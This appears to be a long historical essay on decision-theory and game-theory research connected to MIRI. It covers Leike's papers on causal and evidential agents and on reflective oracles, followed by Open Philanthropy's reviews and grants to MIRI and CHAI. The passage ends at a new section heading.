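Jan Leike came to MIRI's Oxford workshop in November 2013 from the University of Freiburg. When Leike attended the second introductory workshop on logical decision theory in June 2015, MIRI listed Leike's affiliation as the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Leike finished a doctoral thesis there under Marcus Hutter in November 2016. Two papers from those years take up questions MIRI was also working on, one about Newcomb-like problems and the other about agents that predict each other.

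Hutter had built a mathematical theory of intelligence around an idealised agent, AIXI. AIXI starts with a prior over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider an environment that contains another AIXI. The theory also treats the agent as separate from its environment, as a chess program is separate from the game. MIRI's questions were mostly about cases where this separation fails.

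In the acknowledgements of the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), Leike thanks ANU for scholarships that removed any financial worries. Leike thanks MIRI twice, for making it possible to run "MIRIx" research workshops and as one of six bodies that supported Leike's travel. Leike gives no amounts, but the university seems to have paid for the doctorate and MIRI for some of the meetings. Leike also thanks four fellow students for encouraging more reading of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, a blog with many of the same readers, so some of the forum's influence came through friends in Canberra.

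### Causal and evidential choices over time

The first of the two papers, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), started at a MIRI-sponsored MIRIx workshop in Canberra. Tom Everitt was another student in the group, and according to the thesis, he and Leike contributed equally. The three thank Nate Soares of MIRI for feedback and acknowledge an Australian Research Council grant. The paper came out in the same month as the Berkeley workshop, so it is very unlikely to have come from that weekend.

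Earlier work had compared causal and evidential decision theory in one-shot choices, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts and observes again and again. Everitt and colleagues give the environment a hidden state *s*, which can influence both the agent's action *a* and its next observation *e*. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the second box is full. For a single choice, the two theories predict the observation as follows:

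- Evidential: P(*e* | *a*) = Σₛ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) P(*s* | *a*)
- Causal: P(*e* | do(*a*)) = Σₛ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) P(*s*)

The notation do(*a*) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks the action as set from outside, so the action carries no information about the hidden state. The formulas differ only in the last factor, because an evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden state based on its own action and a causal agent does not.

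Evidential theory has two natural extensions to repeated choices. An action-evidential agent conditions on its past experience and its next action. A policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole plan gives the same predictions as intervening on the next action, so causal theory has only one extension. Under all three rules, the agent adds up expected utility step by step and accepts only plans it would still want to follow when the time came.

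The paper shows where evidential agents do badly by replacing the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10. Petting a kitten adds 1. Infected agents pet kittens with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. For an evidential agent, petting implies an 80% chance of infection and is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, while refraining is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the agent doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent puts the chance of infection at 50% either way. Petting is then worth −4 and refraining −5, so it pets the kitten.

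The two evidential rules recommend different choices when the agent can first have a doctor remove the parasite, at a loss of 4 units of utility. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten later, and neither kind of evidential agent would pet it. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat this as evidence about its health until a kitten appears, so it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3 and goes. The policy-evidential agent already treats its plan not to pet kittens as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and does not go.

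The two rules are different, but the result in this example depends on how one models an irrelevant choice. In the model, an agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still takes a second action, which has no effect and has probability one half. The plan must specify that action too, so conditioning on the plan halves the weight of exactly the histories where the agent is ill. Without the idle action, the same formula would value staying away at about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor as well.

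Two variants of Newcomb's problem separate causal from evidential agents. In one, the agent may look into the second box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. An action-evidential agent therefore expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it does not, so it prefers not to look. A policy-evidential agent also declines to look, because it treats a plan to look and take both boxes as evidence that the second box is empty, and values that plan at only $11,000. In the other variant, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, because the contract will cause the predictor to fill the box.

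| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Parasite | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Parasite with doctor | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

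Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whether the agent "wins", meaning it ends up with the most utility. This was also the standard on LessWrong and at MIRI. By that standard, causal theory fails in the Newcomb cases and evidential theory fails in the parasite cases, so they accept neither. They add that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between two copies of a program. Timeless and updateless decision theory were meant to capture that connection, but in their view nobody had yet stated either theory explicitly enough to use. The paper gave MIRI's question a formal setting in reinforcement learning without settling it.

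### The grain of truth problem

The second paper is about several agents that learn to predict each other. It starts from a theorem the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. In their setting, players repeat a known game forever. Each has a prior over the strategies the others might use, updates it after every round, and plays whatever is best given its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if each prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy. Without this positive probability, the "grain of truth", a player may never learn to predict the others, because updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

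The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the other players are also Bayesian. Each player's prior has to include the strategies that are optimal under the other players' priors, and those strategies depend on what the others believe about that player. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

A small class of strategies can work, such as one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any belief about such an opponent is to cooperate until its defection seems close enough and then defect, which is another strategy in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the best response may lie outside the class if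 it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

The obvious larger classes of strategies fail too. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give each one positive probability. The computable strategies are countable, but the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable, so a Bayesian player has to be more powerful than any opponent in its prior. AIXI has the same difficulty, and Hutter listed the grain of truth problem among open questions in 2009.

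The game of matching pennies shows why this matters. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If each player tried to predict the other by running its program, the simulations would never end. The players also could not both make correct, definite predictions, because then both would win every round, and only one can. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads with probability one half. But a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in an impossibility theorem in 2001. If one changes the payoffs by tiny random amounts, exact ties have probability zero, and the players fail to learn to predict each other.

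### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A query names a program, an input and a fraction *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*. The oracle has to follow these rules:

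- If the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers no.
- Otherwise the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

The last rule applies when the probability is exactly *p*, and also to some programs that might run forever without producing an output.

The oracle needs this freedom to handle programs that query it about themselves. For example, a program might query whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were less than one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, making *q* equal to 1. If *q* were more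 than one half, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no, making *q* equal to 0. The only consistent value is one half, so an oracle that could give only definite answers would have no consistent reply.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. They used a fixed-point argument to show that some assignment gives only answers that the rules then allow. John Nash used a similar argument to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

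This argument does not construct an oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates one. It works through a list of all possible queries. At stage *k*, it assigns approximate answers to the first *k* queries, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the programs for *k* steps to check that the answers are consistent so far. It extends the assignment if it can and backtracks if it cannot. The search never runs out of candidates because a true oracle exists, and it eventually stops revising any given stage because each stage has finitely many candidates. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, though one never knows how close they are. Leike and colleagues also prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, since the oracle's freedom to answer at random removes too much information.

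A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (*V*(heads) − *V*(tails) + 1)/2, where *V* is the expected value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The oracle must answer correctly if one action is better, but may answer at random if the two are equally good.

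In a single round of matching pennies, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's formula reduces to *q*₂ and the second player's to 1 − *q*₁. If *q*₂ were above one half, the first player would certainly choose heads, so the second would certainly choose tails, making *q*₂ zero. Values of *q*₂ below one half, and values of *q*₁ above or below it, lead to similar contradictions. Both players therefore choose heads with probability exactly one half. They randomise only because the oracle has no other consistent way to answer them.

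The class that solves the problem consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. Such a program can also combine all the possible environments into a single prior and find a best response to it, so Bayesian players belong to the class they have beliefs about. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to this construction because the class is countable, which rules out changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs through the programs that never halt, which is enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

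### What the convergence theorem says

The main theorem covers a harder case than Kalai and Lehrer's, in which the players do not know the game and may not even know there are other players. In this case, Bayesian reasoning can fail despite a grain of truth. Suppose the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third, although either could win every round by adapting to the other. Leike and colleagues show that there are priors under which both players keep to these routines forever. Each player believes that departing from its routine would very likely lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields some reward, the player sticks to it and never finds out that this belief is false.

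The solution is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The randomness makes the player try things that a cautious Bayesian player would avoid. The theorem applies to any computable game with finitely many players who all use this method with the same oracle. As the game goes on, the probability that a given player is doing within ε of the best it could do against the others approaches 1, for any positive margin ε.

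The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It also does not guarantee sensible play in situations that never come up, since the players have no chance to learn about them. Leike and colleagues call the result purely theoretical, though they expect the approximation procedure could lead to practical methods.

The players converge to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which matters for the dispute between decision theories. Each player chooses the best response to the others' strategies and treats them as independent of its own choice. Two identical players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would therefore both defect, even though each could predict the other perfectly. The paper shows how agents of equal power can have consistent beliefs about each other, which any decision theory for such agents needs, but its agents still choose as causal decision theory recommends.

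### MIRI's part and Hutter's part

Leike divides the credit in a footnote to the thesis. Taylor and Fallenstein, both at MIRI when the paper appeared, developed reflective oracles from Christiano's earlier ideas. Fallenstein sketched the proof that one can approximate such an oracle, and Leike worked it out. Leike claims the rest of the chapter, including the multi-agent results, apart from minor editing. The shorter paper, published at the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, refers readers to the thesis for those proofs.

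Most of the other components came from Hutter's line of work, including the general model of agents and environments and a theorem that a Bayesian agent learns the true value of the strategy it is following. The priors that trap players in a routine come from a 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter. Leike, Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Laurent Orseau had shown that a single agent using Thompson sampling eventually performs as well as one that knows its environment. Leike and colleagues thank Hutter and Everitt for comments on the grain of truth paper, but Hutter is not an author.

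MIRI therefore played a different part in each paper. In the work with Everitt, the question came from MIRI's field and the methods from Hutter's. The grain of truth problem came from game theory, and MIRI supplied the device that solved it, reflective oracles. Game theorists had known of the problem for 22 years when reflective oracles appeared, so Leike probably would not soon have found the device elsewhere.

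Co-authorship and the footnote establish that these people collaborated, but the evidence that the workshops brought them together is weaker. Fallenstein attended both workshops that Leike did, but Taylor attended neither. MIRI lists the project for the June 2015 weekend as "Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case", which is at least close to the mathematics of reflective oracles.

### Use in 2025

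Nine years later Leike, Taylor and Hutter returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo. By then Leike was at the AI company Anthropic, Hutter at Google DeepMind and ANU, and Taylor at the Median Group. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, supported the work through a grant to Wyeth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects the earlier paper's claim that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues write that the earlier paper had neither formulated that problem quite correctly nor proved a solution, and they supply the missing proof. The theorem about unknown games stands, and they prove it again in a more general form.

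Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify modeling human beings as players who all consult the same oracle. The assumption of a shared oracle is more natural when an agent is predicting itself, and they apply their method to Self-AIXI, an agent that Hutter and others proposed in 2023. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead uses a learned model of itself to predict what it will do later, then chooses the current action that looks best given that prediction. Its model can be accurate only if the agent's own strategy is among those it considers, which amounts to a grain of truth about itself. Reflective oracles provide a class of strategies that meets this condition. The argument that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI still relies on one unproven technical assumption.

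The choice between causal and evidential reasoning also comes up in a footnote by Wyeth and colleagues. They report that a formula in the 2023 paper fails to update on the agent's latest action. Taken literally, the formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist for one step, while the rest of that paper implies an evidential one. They treat this as a mistake and correct it.

In November 2025, researchers at Google took self-prediction further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they have to treat themselves as part of the universe they are uncertain about. This lets them reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, and cooperate in ways that agents separate from their environment cannot. The idea is close to the one behind cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, but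 the setting is multi-agent reinforcement learning. Like the grain of truth paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* draws on both Hutter's theory of AIXI and MIRI's reflective oracles. It extends the theory, and it builds on the oracles, introduced by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, to make the agents' predictions of each other consistent.

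## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI and its grants

In 2016, the year the grain of truth paper appeared, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much to give MIRI. It had been talking to MIRI for years, but its staff found the research hard to judge. MIRI worked outside academia and its papers often fell between established subfields, so few people clearly had the background to assess them. Open Philanthropy therefore paid computer scientists to write journal-style reviews of a sample of the work. It published its conclusions and many of the reviews, which show in unusual detail what academics thought of this research.

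### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly pay for new hires. This also reduced the chance of including older work with Paul Christiano, who was one of the review's technical advisors. The other three advisors were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI.

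Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight anonymous external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It asked them how long someone else in their field would need to get similar results. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisors and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

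The fifth item, logical induction, received no external review. MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews. MIRI thought logical induction was more impressive than its older work.

Four of the five items were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. None was about decision theory, so the review tested it only indirectly. One advisor doubted that progress on logical uncertainty would help with counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would follow from a different choice). Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* with the example of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where an agent needs a way to assign probabilities to its own program's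 possible outputs before it can reason well about the choice. MIRI's decision theory therefore depends on a theory of logical uncertainty, but it could still be wrong even if that theory were good.

### What the reviewers found

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received the most favorable external review. HOL is a logic that some software uses to check mathematical proofs, and the paper deals with the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of building a program that can rely on proofs made in its own system. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for reasoning about a program that checks proofs about another proof-checking program, and so on to any chosen depth. Greater depth requires assuming that larger infinite sets exist. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external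 reviewer estimates that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and that one of them could finish it in well under a year. The reviewer also notes that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. Both advisors who read the paper respected the work but doubted that practical AI systems would face the Löbian obstacle.

*Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, while respecting the logical relations between them. One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw little reason to care about the properties they established. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no procedure could determine how close an estimate was to its final value. The other external reviewer wanted natural examples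 where the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms did not. An advisor objected that the theorems describe what a system will do eventually, while safety depends on what it does with limited time. The advisor preferred work such as double Q-learning, which corrects a known tendency of some reinforcement learning systems to overestimate how good their situation is.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* got the worst reviews. It is about a forecaster that predicts the results of longer and longer computations, and so must wait longer and longer to learn whether it was right. If the result of the *n*th computation takes about e*ⁿ* steps to arrive, then after *T* steps the forecaster has seen only about log *T* results. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that it can still come to predict as well as the best method available to it, provided that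 method is already optimal given the observations so far. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof, and thought an expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

Reviewers disagreed about *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and Open Philanthropy did not publish those reviews.

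Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. It was much less sure of the second conclusion than the first. Its advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

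The comparison with a graduate student is weak as a measurement because it summarises a conversation among the advisors, and Open Philanthropy did not put any other group's papers through the same process. The individual reviews are more informative because they give specific reasons. Several reviewers independently complained that the results hold only in the long run or with unlimited computing power, and so reveal little about any system that someone might build. This complaint would also apply to much of MIRI's other work, including reflective oracles.

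### MIRI's forecasts and reply

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares estimated how likely an external reviewer was to consider each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Favourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Reviews not published |
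| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear but unexciting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unfavourable |

Soares was right that most reviewers would be unimpressed, and he predicted some of their specific complaints. But he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of the favourable review it received. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, and one reviewer then said that its validity "cannot be established". Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. He answered other criticisms well. When the same reviewer asked why the paper ignored a standard forecasting method, he pointed out that one of its examples was designed to show that method failing.

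MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they discussed the work for much longer than they had time for. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence against the research. But it also meant MIRI had no good way to show outsiders that the research was succeeding, so having predicted a bad review was not much of a defence against it.

In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable and the reviews "generally negative". It mainly argued that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were more important than they looked because they had led directly to logical induction. Soares had thought of the two papers as a single result, and agreed that neither was particularly compelling alone.

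Soares and the advisors disagreed more deeply about how people would make AI safe. Soares accepted that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. Compared with the advisors, Soares thought that aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder, and that basic research was more likely to change which kind of advanced AI came first.

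Soares argued that MIRI was useful partly because its problems were often an awkward fit for academia. His examples of results from unusual tools were logical induction, the proof-based approach to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the solution to the grain of truth problem, and the use of causal graphs to represent the non-causal links in Newcomb-like problems. The last three were much closer to decision theory than anything in the review. The review left out the grain of truth paper, which Soares had listed among MIRI's top five results and thought academics were most likely to admire. He had put its chance of a "good" external verdict at 40% or more, higher than for any paper the reviewers received.

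### Why MIRI received $500,000

Before the grant, MIRI spent less than $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of its funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Because of the review, Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal after a year. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible.

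Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money mostly concerned the organisation rather than its papers. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and was early to describe the value alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system goals that match what people want. It had also helped other researchers and organisations that Open Philanthropy considered useful. A grant would support an unusual approach that conventional funders were likely to neglect, and might increase the number of technical people thinking about AI risk. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also allowed that its assessment might be wrong, noting that Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

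Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, MIRI may have helped to develop some questions while making it harder for university researchers to take them up. Open Philanthropy gave no examples to support this impression, but MIRI staff reviewed the account before publication.

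### Logical induction and the 2017 renewal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had rejected in 2016. The decision came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

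Logical induction is a market-based approach to logical uncertainty. The probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and no efficient trader can exploit the prices without limit. A theorem prover gradually supplies the market with proved statements. Suppose the market kept pricing pairs of mutually exclusive statements at 60 cents per statement. A trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and owe at most $1, making at least 20 cents per pair. Or suppose the market kept charging 20 cents for shares in "this digit of π is 7" for a series of distant digits. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, as they appear to be, a trader selling the shares would make 10 cents on each, on average. To prevent both kinds of profit, the prices have to respect logical relations and reflect statistical patterns. The algorithm simulates a growing collection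 of traders and looks for prices at which their combined trades cannot make a significant profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

This explains why MIRI valued the two papers the reviewers disliked. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with the logical relations and *Asymptotic Convergence* with the patterns. According to Soares, the simple methods for each goal had seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. In 2016, one advisor had already written that the difficulty of reconciling the two kinds of reasoning was perhaps more interesting than *Inductive Coherence* itself.

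Logical induction does not resolve the reviewers' complaint about practicality, because the algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and its guarantees are about the long run. But it gives decision theorists a coherent way to describe an agent that is uncertain about what its own program will output, and Caspar Oesterheld, at Carnegie Mellon, later built a theory of rational choice on it. In 2016 Soares reported that progress on logical uncertainty had already led to new ideas in decision theory, though they were at a very early stage.

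The renewal shows how much one respected academic's review could influence this funder. Open Philanthropy did not say that its advisors had changed their minds, and on balance their opinions still left it sceptical. But it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One favourable review is weak evidence that a field has accepted a result, but Open Philanthropy needed only enough evidence to justify a risky grant.

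### The 2019 and 2020 grants

Open Philanthropy had planned a more thorough reassessment of MIRI two years after the first grant, but it describes no new technical review in its accounts of the later grants. A committee that advised it on grants to effective altruist organisations set the size of the February 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The two-year grant totalled $2,652,500 after an addition that November. MIRI planned to use the money for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

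The same committee set the amount of the 2020 grant at $7,703,750. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. MIRI (2020) announced that the grant would last two years and was the largest it had received so far. Together with the remainder of the 2019 money, it provided $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. About $1.46 million of the grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a partnership that Open Philanthropy later decided not to continue. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records that the foundation Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of funds, gave the other $6,243,750.

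Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI total $14,606,250. It gave MIRI another $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. MIRI could spend the general grants as it liked, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention decision theory in its stated purposes. The grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy kept MIRI's researchers employed, but not that it wanted answers to Newcomb-like problems.

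Much of the money may not have gone to agent foundations. In 2017 MIRI began to shift its main focus to new alignment projects that relied more on engineering, and these remained its priority until 2020. All but $500,000 of the general support came in October 2017 or later, so the favourable review of logical induction helped to raise money for an organisation that was already turning to other work.

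### What Open Philanthropy paid for at Berkeley

In August 2016, shortly before MIRI announced its first grant, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). This was about $1.1 million a year, more than twice what MIRI received. The table compares all the grants to CHAI with the general grants to MIRI.

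| Date | Recipient | Amount | Years | Main stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 | Building an academic field; Stuart Russell's standing |
| September 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 | MIRI's past influence; a neglected approach; uncertainty about the review |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 | Favourable review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 | General support; committee set the amount |
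| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | 2 | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 | General support; committee set the amount |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 | More research and student training |

Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI total $17,710,796, about $3.1 million more than its general support for MIRI. But it continued to fund MIRI, and by the end was giving it more per year than CHAI. MIRI's 2020 grant was worth about $3.9 million a year, compared with about $2.4 million for CHAI's 2021 grant.

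Open Philanthropy judged MIRI and CHAI by different standards. It explained the grant to launch CHAI without discussing the quality of any particular paper. It described Russell as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew, and as having a good reputation throughout the field. It expected a center at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build a career in it, and to secure the subject's place within machine learning. Russell would not have announced such a center without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely source in the near future. It gave a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one Open Philanthropy advisor.

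This difference was partly reasonable, because other academics had been judging Russell's work for decades and Open Philanthropy could rely on their opinion, whereas for MIRI it had to commission one. But it was also paying for the university setting, because a center could train students and make the subject respectable. The later grants had similar aims. The 2019 money was for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the purpose of the largest grant as expanding research and student training.

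CHAI's proposed research topics were mostly about human values, such as how a system could infer them from text and video, and how it could allow for human inconsistency. The topics did not include Newcomb-like problems or logical uncertainty. Two of the people involved, Russell and Joseph Halpern of Cornell, had spoken at the Cambridge conference on self-prediction a year earlier, so they already knew of these questions. But the launch grant is not evidence that anyone intended CHAI to study them.

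### MIRI's change of strategy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and kept supporting its agent foundations team, but did not try to expand it. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

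The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly doubtful that such work could produce significant results in time, given the rapid progress in AI. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) described the decision as eliminating the team. At the time of writing, Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding to continue. Without MIRI, the researchers again depended on individual grants or jobs.

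MIRI had enough money that it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019, and it reported annual spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2023 (MIRI, 2024). When it held a fundraiser in December 2025, it described its work as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025), though it still supported a small amount of alignment research. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, later gave it $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI intended to use its larger reserves to hire more people and carry out more ambitious plans.

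The 2016 advisors' warning about deep learning looks well founded ten years later. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks trained on data and with reinforcement learning rather than derived from a theory of ideal reasoning. The advisors had in mind the 20 years to 2036, and in an autumn 2023 poll, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years, within that period. Soares hoped that basic research might change which kind of AI came first, but it has not done so.

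The advisors also doubted that reasoning problems of this kind would matter much for the safety of such systems, and that doubt is harder to settle. MIRI's leaders did not concede the point when they gave up on agent foundations. They still thought that people understood far too little about how to align systems smarter than humans, but no longer expected mathematical research to provide that understanding before someone built one.

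## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

CHAI researchers and their collaborators published two papers in 2022 on questions that MIRI's circle had worked on for years, although Open Philanthropy did not launch CHAI to study Newcomb-like problems. One paper is about programs that read each other's code, and the other is about agents that all follow the same policy.

### A center for learning human preferences

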